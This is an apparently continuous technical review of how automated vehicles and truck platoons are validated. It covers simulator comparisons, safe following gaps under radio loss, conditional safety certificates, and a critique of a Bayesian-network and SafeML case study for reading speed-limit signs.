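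Many of the differences came from the motion of the car and pedestrian. In about 15% of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios, the smallest distance between them differed by at least 5 metres in PreScan. The pedestrians also looked and ran differently, and the simulators had different sensor models. Pro-SiVIC sent data every 40 milliseconds, but PeVi's software lost about a fifth of the messages. The researchers therefore repeated each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

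The two simulators gave different results even on an empty road, so there is little reason to expect closer results in city traffic or fog. Borg and colleagues recommend using more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this with tests of a lane-keeping system. Two general simulators together predicted its failures on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular vehicle, better than either did alone. The method prioritizes failures that occur in both simulators. That makes sense when track time is scarce, but a failure in only one simulator may still be real. Matching results can also be wrong, because both simulators can have the same flaw, such as leaving out the glare of a low sun.

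### Simulators built from recordings and generative models

Newer simulators reconstruct a scene from the camera and lidar data of a real drive. Testers can then run the driving software in the reconstruction and compare the result with what the car did on the road. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use such pairs to correct simulated results. Their formula is

estimate = average of (real − *β* × simulated) over the pairs + *β* × average of all additional simulated results

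where *β* sets how strongly the simulation counts. Suppose *β* is 1, the simulated car keeps 11 metres from other vehicles on average, and the pairs show that real distances are 0.5 metres shorter. The estimate is then 10.5 metres. A constant error in the simulator cancels out.

Additional simulations help more when simulated and real results correlate more closely. Luo and colleagues used 138 pairs of real and simulated drives through junctions, plus 781 additional simulations. The correlation for the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995. With the correction, the 138 real drives gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have given alone. In a separate experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation barely reduced the number of real runs needed.

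Luo and colleagues point out that the method estimates averages. The average distance can be safe even if a rare drive ends in a collision. The real and simulated drives in each pair also used the same version of the driving software. A retrained version may take a different path through the scene, which could lower the correlation.

According to *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026), images reconstructed from a recorded drive break down if the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded the scene from there. Waymo's simulator instead uses a generative model, trained on a very large collection of videos, to produce new camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction or create events that the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

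Such scenes help find weaknesses. If the car drives towards the elephant, engineers can investigate why. It is harder to draw conclusions when the car stops correctly, because nobody has recordings of real elephants from Waymo's sensors to compare with the artificial data. To test a sign reader, the simulator would also have to keep the digits correct and legible in every frame of the approach. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

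### Judging whether a simulator is credible

A simulator can look convincing and still be a poor predictor of how the car will drive. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, therefore proposes comparing the car's path in a real drive with its path in a simulated copy of the same situation. Urtasun's company, Waabi, reports a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, where

realism score = (1 − average relative distance between the two paths) × 100

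This is better than comparing general statistics, such as how often the car brakes hard. Those could match even if the car brakes for phantom pedestrians in the simulator and for pieces of tyre on the real road.

But a score of 99.7% does not make a simulator accurate enough for every purpose. If the distance is relative to the length of the drive, 0.3% of 500 metres is 1.5 metres, which can decide whether a car hits a pedestrian. The published examples are ordinary lane changes and merges on main roads, and the average may be very different for an emergency stop in rain. The score also comes from the company that sells the technology.

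The team therefore needs evidence that the simulator is valid for each use. To test a sign classifier in fog, it could drive past real signs in fog, reconstruct the same approaches in the simulator and compare which signs the classifier misreads in each. It should count the signs misread only on the road separately from those misread only in the simulator, because missing errors that occur on the road lets a dangerous system pass, while errors that occur only in simulation waste engineers' time. Updating the simulator or the classifier can change both counts, so the team has to repeat part of the comparison after each update.

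### Can the driver serve as the fallback?

PeVi only displays a warning and doesn't brake. In the 171 PreScan scenarios in which it detected the pedestrian, the car still hit the pedestrian because the simulated car had no driver to react. Whether such a system prevents accidents depends on how much time the warning gives the driver and how the driver responds.

A driving simulator puts a person in a cabin surrounded by screens and lets researchers introduce an error at a chosen moment. For example, they could show one group of drivers a false "80" on the dashboard near a school and let the car accelerate by itself for another group. The false limit does harm only if drivers in the first group act on it, while those in the second group can feel the acceleration but have less time to react. If the car accelerates from 50 km/h at 1.5 m/s², a driver who brakes after two seconds has reached 61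 km/h, and one who brakes after four seconds has reached 72 km/h.

The time a driver takes to touch the steering wheel after a take-over request is easy to measure but can be misleading, because a driver may grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know why the car gave the warning. Researchers also have to measure when the driver looks at the road and whether the driver's next action is correct. The slowest drivers matter more than the average, because a warning that comes early enough for most people can still come too late for one in ten.

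The number of participants limits what such an experiment can show. ISO 26262 rates a hazard C2 if at least 90% of drivers can control it, and C1 if at least 99% can. If all 20 participants avoid the accident, the true share of drivers who can avoid it could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, 29 participants without a failure are needed to support 90%, and 299 to support 99%. Experiments with a few dozen people can therefore support a C2 rating at best.

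Even a large experiment can't easily reproduce a driver's trust in the system. Suppose a car meets the earlier target of one false "80" in 50,000 signs and passes one of these signs per hour. Someone who drives for an hour a day would see the error about once in 137 years. An experiment that presents it once in a one-hour session makes it 50,000 times as frequent. The participants have no time to develop the trust that can stop drivers checking the signs, and they probably expect something to happen. They also know they can't get hurt.

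Platoons leave drivers even less time to react. If the vehicle 11 metres ahead brakes to a stop from 80 km/h and the following driver brakes equally hard but one second later, the follower needs 22 metres more to stop and hits it. A driver who wants to leave the platoon and drive manually first needs a larger gap. Widening it from 11 to 44 metres, which is two seconds at 80 km/h, takes about 24 seconds if the vehicle drives 5 km/h slower than the one ahead.

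An attentive driver can correct many errors that develop slowly, such as a wrong speed limit on an empty road. But a 90% chance of correction reduces the risk by only a factor of ten, and by less if low sun blinds the driver as well as the camera. The vehicle must therefore slow down or increase its distance from the vehicle ahead by itself for as long as a person might need to respond.

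## What perception must deliver in a platoon

A car driving alone can slow down when its perception is unreliable, usually with little harm. A follower in a platoon has less room to do this safely, with one vehicle a few metres ahead and often another a few metres behind. How close it may drive depends on how quickly and reliably it detects what the vehicle ahead is doing.

### How large the gap has to be

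Suppose two lorries are driving at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, and the one in front brakes to a stop. If both brake equally hard, the follower loses only the distance it covers before its own brakes act:

gap = speed × delay

Illustrative delays of 0.1 seconds for a radio message, 0.5 seconds for the follower's own sensors and 1.5 seconds for a person give gaps of 2.2, 11 and 33 metres.

Lorries with different loads, tyres and brakes do not brake equally hard. A vehicle's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 80 km/h, a leader braking at 6 m/s² stops in 41 metres, while a follower that manages only 5 m/s² needs 49. The gap must therefore be 8 metres longer, for a total of about 10 metres if the follower is alerted by radio and 19 if it relies on its own sensors.

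*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious formula, which allows for the possibility that the follower is accelerating when the leader starts to brake. If the follower accelerates at 1 m/s² during a half-second delay, it needs another 2.4 metres.

Differences in braking ability can matter more than the delay. *Cooperative Safety Critical CPS Platooning in SafeCOP* (Medawar, Scholle and Šljivo) allows vehicles with a maximum deceleration anywhere between 5 and 8 m/s² into a platoon with gaps as short as 5 metres. At 80 km/h, a follower that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs a gap of 18.5 metres behind a leader that brakes at 8 m/s², even with no delay. A 5-metre gap is therefore safe at this speed only if the vehicles with stronger brakes limit their braking or drive at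 the back.

### Opening the gap when data fail

A follower that loses its radio link has to rely on its own sensors, so it needs a larger gap. Medawar and colleagues set out rules for this. Each vehicle should send its data within 50 milliseconds. A message counts as late after that and as missing after 100 milliseconds. The last column of the table gives the delay that each gap covers at 80 km/h with equal braking.

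| Data reaching the follower | Minimum gap | Delay covered |
|---|---|---|
| Radio data late or missing up to 3 times a second | 5 m | 0.23 s |
| Radio data late or missing 3 to 6 times a second | 10 m | 0.45 s |
| Radio data worse than that, own sensor data good | 20 m | 0.90 s |
| Own sensor data also late or missing more than 3 times a second | 30 m | 1.35 s |

In the last two rows the vehicle falls back to ACC and then to plain cruise control. Even the largest gap is slightly too short for a person who needs 1.5 seconds to react.

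Opening the gap takes time, as it does before a driver takes over. A vehicle travelling 5 km/h slower than the one ahead takes 11 seconds to widen the gap from 5 to 20 metres. If the leader brakes hard before then, the gap is still too short. Slowing down faster would help, but it would also shorten the gap to the vehicle behind.

These rules check only that data arrive on time. A learned detector that reports the trailer ahead as 12 metres away when it is 7 metres away would still satisfy every condition in the table if the report were on time. The follower therefore also needs a run-time monitor for its perception, and it should widen the gap when the monitor rejects an output, just as it does when a message is missing.

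### Which sign errors matter

An ACC system holds the desired speed or, if that is not possible, follows the vehicle ahead (Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann, *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance*). Reading a speed limit sign too high therefore affects a follower very differently from reading it too low.

If a follower misreads a "60" sign as "80", it sets its target speed to 80 but stays at 60 behind the vehicle ahead. The error takes effect only when the vehicle ahead changes lane or the platoon splits up. The follower then accelerates because of a sign it may have passed minutes earlier.

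If a follower misreads "80" as "30", it brakes although the vehicle ahead does not. The gap to the vehicle behind it then shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by that vehicle's delay in braking, assuming both brake equally hard. For a drop of 50 km/h, the gap shrinks by 1.4 metres with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 7 metres with 0.5 seconds and 21 metres with 1.5 seconds. At a gap of 11 metres, an automated follower would avoid a collision, but a human driver would not.

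| Vehicle that misreads the sign | Reads "60" as "80" | Reads "80" as "30" |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | The whole platoon drives too fast | The whole platoon brakes |
| Follower in the middle | No effect until it loses the vehicle ahead | It brakes in front of the next follower, and the platoon splits |
| Last follower | No effect until it loses the vehicle ahead | It brakes in front of ordinary traffic, which gets no radio warning |

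The hazard analysis for a single car rated it worse to read a speed limit as too high than as too low. For a follower, reading it as too low may be worse, so the team has to repeat the analysis for each position in the platoon.

Following lorries also have a poor view of signs. Suppose the trailer ahead is 2.5 metres wide and the sign stands 4 metres to the side of the lorry's centre line. With a gap of 11 metres, a camera in the middle of the cab can see the sign only within the last 35 metres, and with a gap of 5 metres, only within the last 16. At 80 km/h, the lorry covers 16 metres in 0.7 seconds, and a camera recording 25 images a second takes 18 in that time. Fewer than 18 show the sign, because it leaves the picture before the lorry reaches it.

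The simplest remedy is for followers to adopt the speed limit that the leader sends and not to brake on their own reading alone. The leader's sign reader, or its driver, then determines the speed of every vehicle. A follower that loses contact with the leader has to rely on its own readings, but the trailer ahead may have hidden the last sign. It should therefore keep to the last limit it received until it has read a new sign reliably.

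### String stability

A platoon is string stable if a disturbance gets smaller as it passes from the front to the back. Suppose the leader briefly slows by 5 km/h. If each follower's dip in speed is 10% smaller than that of the vehicle ahead, the sixth follower slows by only 2.7 km/h. If each dip is 10% larger, the sixth follower slows by 8.9 km/h, and vehicles at the back of a longer platoon might have to brake hard because the leader eased off the accelerator.

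Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann explain that a row of vehicles that all use ACC is not string stable, because the delays of sensors, processing, engines and brakes add up along the row. Radio data remove part of this delay. If each follower keeps a constant time gap, so that its distance grows with speed, it needs data only from the vehicle directly ahead. Keeping a constant distance of perhaps 5 metres at any speed also requires regular data from the leader, and the vehicles at the back lose the leader's messages most often because they are farthest away.

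Short perception errors matter here too. If a follower brakes for half a second because of a phantom obstacle, the disturbance shrinks as it travels back through a string-stable platoon but grows in an unstable one.

### Simulating a crowded radio channel

In *PlatoonSAFE*, Hasan, Gorospe and colleagues present an open-source simulator that combines traffic, vehicle control and radio. They simulated a platoon of seven vehicles driving at about 100 km/h while the leader's speed rose and fell every five seconds. Another 400 vehicles around the platoon each sent 50 messages a second, so many of the platoon's messages were lost or delayed.

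Vehicles keeping a constant distance collided in 5 of 20 runs at 5 metres and in 5 of 20 at 10 metres. Vehicles keeping a constant time gap did not collide in any run, even at the shortest setting of 0.25 seconds, which is about 9 metres at this speed. The 9-metre gap was safer than the 10-metre one because the time-gap controller does not need the leader's messages. As with the 20 drivers in the earlier example, 20 runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

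The researchers then added a run-time manager to each vehicle. Ten times a second, it checks how long ago the last messages from the leader and the vehicle ahead arrived. If no message has arrived from the vehicle ahead for more than 100 milliseconds, the manager widens the gap by a quarter. After 800 milliseconds without a message from the leader, it switches to the controller that needs messages only from the vehicle ahead, and after 800 milliseconds without a message from the vehicle ahead, it switches to ACC. The manager prevented the collisions, although the vehicles at the back kept switching between controllers and their gaps kept changing.

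The vehicles might still have been unable to stop in an emergency. Widening a 5-metre gap by a quarter gives 6.25 metres, which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels in 0.23 seconds, yet the manager allows up to 0.8 seconds without communication at that distance. During that time, the follower depends entirely on its own sensors.

Hasan and colleagues tested emergency braking separately, with the manager switched off and every vehicle braking at 8 m/s². In normal braking, each vehicle brakes as soon as it receives the leader's warning or its sensors detect that the vehicle ahead is slowing. In synchronised braking, the leader sends a waiting time based on recent radio delays, and all the vehicles start braking together when that time ends.

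| Braking strategy | Gap before braking | Runs with a collision | Leader's stopping distance | Time until all have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 m | 7 of 10 | 60.8 m | 4.8 s |
| Normal | 13.1 m | 10 of 10 | 60.8 m | 7.1 s |
| Synchronised | 5 m | 2 of 10 | 73.0 m | 4.5 s |
| Synchronised | 13.1 m | 2 of 10 | 91.9 m | 5.2 s |

The larger gap did not help in normal braking. By the simple formula, a 13.1-metre gap covers a delay of 0.47 seconds, so some warnings must have taken longer. Hasan and colleagues explain that larger gaps also put the last vehicles farther from the leader, where they miss more messages.

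Synchronised braking, in which the leader waits for its followers, prevents most collisions within the platoon but adds 12 to 31 metres to the leader's stopping distance. If a broken-down car is 70 metres ahead, the leader can stop in time by braking at once, but hits the car if it waits. The leader therefore has to detect obstacles from farther away than a lorry driving alone would. The followers cannot make up for a late detection, because the vehicles ahead block their view.

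The simulator also includes strategies that avoid waiting. In one, the leader brakes most gently and the last vehicle hardest. In the published example, the leader brakes at 4.4 m/s² and takes 88 metres to stop from 100 km/h, compared with 48 metres at full braking, so this strategy also needs an obstacle detector with a longer range.

### Scale-model trucks with a blocked camera

Testing perception failures with full-size trucks is dangerous, so Lee, Park and colleagues built three trucks at 1:14 scale (*Cyclops*, 2022). Each truck steers by the lane markings in its camera image and uses lidar to measure the distance to the trailer ahead.

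The trailer caused a perception error even though every sensor worked. At a gap of 0.6 metres (8.4 metres at full size), the back of the trailer appeared in the part of the image where the software searched for lane markings, and the second follower eventually left its lane. The researchers then used the distance measured by lidar to cut the trailer out of the image, and the follower stayed in its lane.

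Another test simulated a cut camera cable, after which the software kept receiving the last image. A check detected that the image was not changing although the truck was moving. The truck then stopped using the camera, steered towards the centre of the trailer ahead and alerted the leader, and the whole platoon slowed to a stop. Without this fallback, the truck quickly left the lane.

The test took place on a straight section, at the equivalent of about 40 km/h. The fallback works only while the vehicle ahead stays in its lane. The check detects a frozen image but not a clear image that the software misreads. The models also represent braking distances poorly. They scale down length by a factor of 14 but not time, so a model that brakes at 5 m/s² corresponds to a lorry braking at 70 m/s², which is impossible.

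### Proving that the decisions are safe

A vehicle also has to decide when to join or leave a platoon. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) examines a procedure in which a driver asks the leader for a place, and the vehicle behind that place opens its gap to about 17 metres. After the leader agrees, the driver changes lane. The joining vehicle switches on automatic speed control and then, once it is within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, automatic steering.

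The researchers checked the actual decision software with a model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of events. The model checker proved, for example, that the software never starts the lane change without the leader's agreement. Checking one vehicle's software took about 12 hours, so checking a whole platoon this way was impractical. For a leader and three other vehicles, the researchers used a simplified model that included timing, and those proofs took less than three seconds. One proof showed that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds if each step stays within its assumed time.

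The proofs concern what the software has recorded as true. One property is that automatic speed control stays off unless the software has recorded a lane change. If the perception component wrongly reports the lane change as complete, the software can switch the control on too early without violating the property. The proofs also do not cover speed and steering control. When its data become unreliable, a platoon needs procedures for coping with radio delays and for dissolving the platoon. The software did not yet include these procedures because adding them made the model checker fail.

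### Conditional safety certificates

The lorries in a platoon may come from different manufacturers, and nobody can test every combination in advance. Reich and colleagues propose giving each vehicle a digital dependability identity, a machine-readable file that links the vehicle's safety claims to their evidence and to what the vehicle needs from others. On the road, the vehicle carries a reduced version with a conditional safety certificate. The certificate lists what the vehicle guarantees and the conditions under which each guarantee holds. Experts check these conditions before release, and the vehicles check while driving whether they are met.

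In a two-lorry example, a person drives the leader. The follower is responsible for keeping a safe distance, because it is the only vehicle that can make the platoon safe if the link fails. It needs a radio delay below 300 milliseconds, a reliable measurement of its own speed and a guarantee from the leader about the speed the leader reports. The last column of the table uses the earlier braking figures of 6 and 5 m/s² at 80 km/h.

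| Working speed measurements in the leader | Leader's reported speed is too high by at most | Follower's guarantee | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the wheels and from the engine | 2 km/h | Safe at a short distance | 17 m |
| From the engine only | 4 km/h | Safe at a medium distance | 19 m |
| None | No guarantee | No safe platooning | – |

If the leader's wheel measurement fails, the leader withdraws the first guarantee and offers the second. The follower then widens the gap by about 2 metres, and the platoon can continue. Without such certificates, the designers would always have to assume the worst permitted values, and the lorries would save less fuel.

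The conditions are all yes-or-no statements, which makes them easy to check and quick to evaluate but a poor fit for a learned perception component. A radio delay of 299 milliseconds meets the condition and one of 301 does not, although the risk is almost the same. A sign reader or a distance estimate has some probability of being wrong, and the designers have to turn that into "reliable" or "not reliable" with a threshold. An output just above the threshold then counts the same as a nearly certain one. Doubts can also add up across conditions. If three independent conditions each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 97%, but the certificate counts them all as met.

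More levels would make the steps smaller but would not remove this problem. Reich and colleagues leave probabilistic reasoning to future work, and Bayesian networks are one way to add it.

### Truck platooning in 2026

Truck platooning is still mostly limited to trials and early commercial runs. European companies tested it years ago; trans.info's *SANY Truck* describes a trial by the manufacturer MAN and the logistics company DB Schenker on Germany's A9 motorway. Daimler Trucks stopped its platooning work in 2019 after finding smaller fuel savings than it had hoped.

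In the United States, the defence company Kratos (2026) announced in June that a two-lorry platoon had carried racing equipment from North Carolina to California. A person drove the first lorry, and a safety rider sat in the automated second one. The announcement describes the run as a success but doesn't give the gap between the lorries or the number of times the rider had to intervene, so it is weak evidence of safety.

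Ohio and Indiana put two platooning trucks on Interstate 70 in April 2025. In March 2026 they added three trucks with professional drivers at the wheel and driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping (Land Line, *More automated trucks hit I-70*, 2026). Other developers want to do without a lead driver. Kodiak plans to remove the safety observer from its single automated trucks by the end of 2026 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). If driverless trucks succeed, needing fewer drivers will no longer be a reason to platoon, although saving fuel still could be.

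China has gone furthest towards platoons with empty cabs. Pony.ai plans to have one human-driven lorry lead four driverless ones, and in *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup, Set for Mass Production and Deployment* it projects that freight will cost 29% less per kilometre. In April 2026 it reported permits for platoons on two expressways between Beijing and Tianjin. According to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*, a safety operator rides in the first lorry and the cabs behind are empty.

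The person in the first lorry can read the signs and watch for obstacles for the whole platoon, but nobody in the following lorries can take over if the radio link fails or a camera stops working. Each following lorry must detect the failure, widen the gap to the lorry ahead and, if necessary, stop safely using only its remaining sensors.

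## Case study of sign recognition in a simulated platoon

A following lorry with no one in the cab must decide for itself when its data are too uncertain to keep a short gap. Conditional certificates make that decision with yes-or-no conditions. Three papers with some shared authors use probabilities instead, and develop the same example of a platoon with one leader and one follower. *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model, with a speed limit that comes from the roadside or from other vehicles. In *Runtime Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gautam, Gheraibia and colleagues, 2021), the follower reads the limit from traffic signs. Arshadizadeh and colleagues then added SafeML, the monitor that compares new images with the training images.

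### Six states for the follower

The follower must stay a safe distance behind the leader and drive no faster than the speed limit. Kabir and colleagues sort every situation into one of six states, according to which of these conditions the follower meets and whether it can check them. The designers choose an action for each state in advance. Arshadizadeh and colleagues kept the numbering but changed what most of the states mean.

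| State | Situation in the 2019 model | Action in the 2019 model | Name in the 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Safe distance, within the limit | Continue | Fully safe |
| S1 | Safe distance, above the limit | Slow down to the limit | Safe with uncertainty |
| S2 | Gap too short, within the limit | Slow down to widen the gap | Warning |
| S3 | Gap too short, above the limit | Slow down for both reasons | Elevated risk |
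| S4 | Gap far too short, above the limit | Brake to a stop | High risk |
| S5 | Distance or limit cannot be verified | Switch to ACC | Critical ML failure |

Kabir and colleagues tried six sets of input values, one for each state. A follower 6 metres behind the leader, driving at 48 miles per hour (77 km/h) with a valid limit of 50, is in S0 with certainty. Without a valid limit, the result is S5. In that test, however, the two vehicles' measurements of the gap also differed by 0.7 metres, more than the permitted 0.5. Under the model's rules, this is another reason the follower cannot verify its distance.

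The safe distance was 5 metres in all six tests, although the speeds ranged from 37 to 77 miles per hour. At 77 miles per hour (124 km/h), 5 metres allows for a delay of only 0.15 seconds. The tests therefore check the model's logic, and calculating a safe distance is outside the paper's scope.

### From doubtful inputs to a state

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the platoon model, "speed check" depends on whether the speed limit is valid and whether the speed is within it. The state depends on the speed check, the distance and how well the vehicles detect each other. While driving, the follower enters the known values, and the program calculates the probability of each state.

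In one example, Kabir and colleagues entered an 80% chance that the speed was within the limit and made the other inputs uncertain too. The network gave S0 to S5 probabilities of 53%, 13%, 6%, 1%, 0% and 26%. These figures fit a simple multiplication, if the follower can verify its data with a probability of 74% and the distance is safe with a probability of 90%:

P(S0) = 0.74 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 53%

P(S1) = 0.74 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 13%

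P(S2) = 0.74 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 6%

P(S3 or S4) = 0.74 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1%

The remaining 26% goes to S5. The follower acts on the most probable state, so here it continues driving. If two states are about equally probable, the designers can have it choose the more critical one.

This rule ignores how bad each mistake would be. Suppose an unnecessary switch to ACC does one unit of harm, through fuel use and disturbance to the vehicles behind, and continuing with data that the follower should not trust does ten. The expected harm is then 0.26 × 10 = 2.6 units for continuing and 0.74 × 1 = 0.74 for switching. With these values, the follower should switch as soon as the probability of S5 exceeds about 9%. The network supplies the probabilities for this calculation, but none of the three papers includes it.

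### Reading the limit from a sign

Gautam and colleagues trained a classifier on GTSRB that classified at least 90% of the test images correctly. They estimated its uncertainty by adding the disagreement between repeated runs with dropout to the noise in the image, which the network learns to estimate with an additional output. They then used logistic regression to convert the sum into a probability that the reading is correct. This probability replaces the certificate for the speed limit.

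The main example is easy to work by hand. The follower drives at 40 miles per hour and reads a limit of 50. It measures a gap of 5 metres and the leader measures 4, both well above the safe distance of 2 metres. The sign is the only doubtful input. Let *v* be the confidence in the reading. If the limit is valid, every condition is met and the state is S0. If it is not, the follower cannot verify the limit and the state is S5. Therefore

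P(S0) = *v* × 1 + (1 − *v*) × 0 = *v*

P(S5) = *v* × 0 + (1 − *v*) × 1 = 1 − *v*

| Confidence in the limit | P(S0) | P(S5) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | Continue |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | Continue |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | Switch to ACC |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | Switch to ACC |

In this example, the network passes the confidence through unchanged, and a program that switched to ACC below 50% would behave the same way. The network becomes useful when several inputs are uncertain. Suppose the confidence in the limit is 70% and each vehicle detects the other with a probability of 80%. If these are independent and S0 requires all three, the probability of S0 is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 45%, so the follower switches to ACC even though each input alone is above 50%.

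A threshold of 50% is very lax for a safety function. At a confidence of 70%, the follower continues normally, although three in ten such readings are false. The original certificate was also meant to guarantee that the limit applies where the follower is driving. The classifier's confidence does not cover this, because a classifier can be 100% confident, and right, that a sign reads "50" even if the sign applies only to an exit ramp.

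The fallback is also harder to justify in the 2021 version than in the 2019 model. In the 2019 model, a follower that could not verify outside data switched to ACC and relied on its own sensors. In the 2021 version, the follower's own camera is in doubt, yet the follower responds by relying more on its own sensors. That may still be safe, because ACC can measure the gap by radar, but it does not resolve the doubt about the speed limit.

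Gautam and colleagues generated all the inputs artificially except those for the speed limit and its validity. They do not say which images, if any, produced the four round confidence values.

### The test on three colour channels

Arshadizadeh and colleagues replace the graded confidence with a yes-or-no flag from SafeML. The program calculates the Wasserstein distance between a single sign image and the training images of the class the classifier chose, separately for red, green and blue. The bootstrap test then gives a p-value for each colour, the share of random samples at least as far from the training data as the sign image is.

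By the paper's formula, the program flags an image if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or lower. For example, it flags an image with p-values of 0.20 for red, 0.03 for green and 0.004 for blue because of the blue channel alone. The sentence below the formula reverses the inequality and describes a different rule, by which all three colours must deviate. The next sentence returns to the rule that one colour is enough.

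The choice of rule affects the number of false alarms. If the colours varied independently, and each p-value fell to 0.01 or below for 1% of good images, the one-colour rule would flag about 3% of good images and the three-colour rule one in a million. In real photographs the colours tend to darken together, so the difference would be smaller. The paper gives p-values for only two images, a "70" misread as "60" and an "80" misread as "120". All six values are 0.0000, so both rules flag both images, and readers cannot tell from these results which rule the program used.

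### Sixteen rows and four results

The Bayesian network takes in the flag, the speed, the distances and the limit that the classifier read. Arshadizadeh and colleagues list 16 runs of the network, six without SafeML and ten with it. In every run, both vehicles measure a gap of 6 metres and the safe distance is 5 metres. The 16 runs produce only four different sets of probabilities.

| SafeML flag | Speed against the limit read | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Runs |
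|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not above it | 42.47% | 13.72% | 11.69% | 15.13% | 12.93% | 4.07% | 5 |
| None | Above it | 10.19% | 9.00% | 20.49% | 31.79% | 24.56% | 3.97% | 3 |
| Raised | Not above it | 2.42% | 2.85% | 6.38% | 12.54% | 21.72% | 54.08% | 6 |
| Raised | Above it | 3.02% | 4.10% | 9.97% | 17.61% | 22.81% | 42.49% | 2 |

As intended, the flag raises the probability of S5 from about 4% to 54.08% or 42.49%, making S5 the most probable state in both cases. But a three-line rule would choose the same state in all 16 runs: switch to ACC if there is a flag, otherwise slow down if the speed is above the limit, otherwise continue. Only the flag and the comparison of speeds change between runs, so the runs do not test the network's ability to weigh several uncertain inputs.

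Individual rows show what the follower would do.

| True limit | Limit read | Speed | SafeML flag | Most probable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 60 km/h | 40 km/h | Raised | S5, 54.08% |
| 120 km/h | 60 km/h | 90 km/h | Raised | S5, 42.49% |
| 80 km/h | 80 km/h | 40 km/h | Raised | S5, 54.08% |
| 80 km/h | 80 km/h | 90 km/h | Raised | S5, 42.49% |
| 60 km/h | 60 km/h | 90 km/h | None | S3, 31.79% |
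| 70 km/h | 70 km/h | 40 km/h | None | S0, 42.47% |

In the first row, the follower is driving at 40 where the limit is 30. SafeML detects the misreading and the follower switches to ACC. But this does not in itself lower the desired speed, so the follower may well keep driving at 40. To correct the error, it would also have to adopt a lower limit, for example from the map or the leader.

The labels do not always fit the results. The paper's text describes the fifth row as a misreading, although the true and predicted classes are the same. One run without SafeML lists a true limit of 80, a limit read of 30 and a speed of 80, yet the network's result is S0. That result makes sense only if the two limits are swapped. The follower would then have misread a "30" sign as "80" and be driving at 80, and the network would give this the same rating as a vehicle obeying a real "80" sign.

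### Where the probabilities come from

The designers set the probabilities in the network, but Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not print the tables, so the results are hard to judge. In 2019, a follower with a gap of 6 metres, a safe distance of 5 metres and a legal speed was in S0 with a probability of 100%. In 2025, the probability of S0 in almost the same situation is 42.47%, with another 28% for elevated or high risk. S0 is still the most probable state, so the follower continues, but a reader cannot find out where the other 58% comes from.

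Small changes to the tables could change the resulting action. For a speeding follower without a flag, S3 leads S4 by only seven percentage points. S3 requires slowing down, while S4 requires emergency measures such as hard braking, which could endanger a vehicle close behind.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) describe a more traceable way to build such a network. They start from the hazard analysis and draw a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can combine to cause a hazard. Each event becomes a variable in the network, and each "and" or "or" in the tree becomes a probability table. For example, if two independent events have probabilities of 10% and 20%, an "and" gives 2% and an "or" gives 28%. Experts set the initial values, and engineers can later refine them with simulation data.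 They connected their network to the controls of a simulated self-parking car and changed the weather while it drove. This shows that such a network can run inside a control loop, but the paper does not compare the resulting confidence with how often the car's detector was wrong.

The most important table entries for the sign reader should come from measurements of the monitor. In the earlier example, the classifier misread 2% of signs, and the monitor rejected 80% of the misreadings and 5% of the correct readings, so only a quarter of the rejected readings were wrong. That share would rise to 77% if the monitor rejected 0.5% of correct readings, and fall to 3% if it rejected 50%, barely above the 2% error rate for all readings. Judging whether 54.08% is a sensible probability for S5 therefore requires knowing how often SafeML flags a correct reading, which Arshadizadeh and colleagues do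 not report.

### One image against a whole class

The experiments concentrated on images that the classifier had misread, and a monitor that flagged every image would catch all of those. The list of runs includes two false alarms, so SafeML also flags some correct readings, but the paper does not report how often this happens or what overall share of misreadings SafeML catches.

False alarms are likely to be common because even an ordinary image can have a large Wasserstein distance from its class. Suppose half the training images of the "60" sign were taken in the shade and have a red value of 60 in every pixel, while the other half were taken in bright sun and have a red value of 180. A new picture taken in the shade also has a red value of 60 in every pixel. It is an ordinary picture, but its distance from the class is 60 because half of the training values differ from its own by 120.

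Suppose the bootstrap test draws random groups of 900 pixels from the training images, as many as in a picture of 30 by 30 pixels. Each group contains dark and bright pixels in nearly equal numbers, so its distance is typically about 2. Practically no group reaches 60, so the p-value is zero and the program flags the picture, as it would every sunny picture. The effect would be weaker for real signs, which contain both light and dark areas, but one photograph will usually still vary less than a whole class of photographs.

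Arshadizadeh and colleagues support one of their flags with a graph that shows a narrow, tall distribution of values for the misread image and a broad one for the training class. An ordinary image could have a similar distribution. But this sign was very dark and partly hidden, so the flag may well have been justified.

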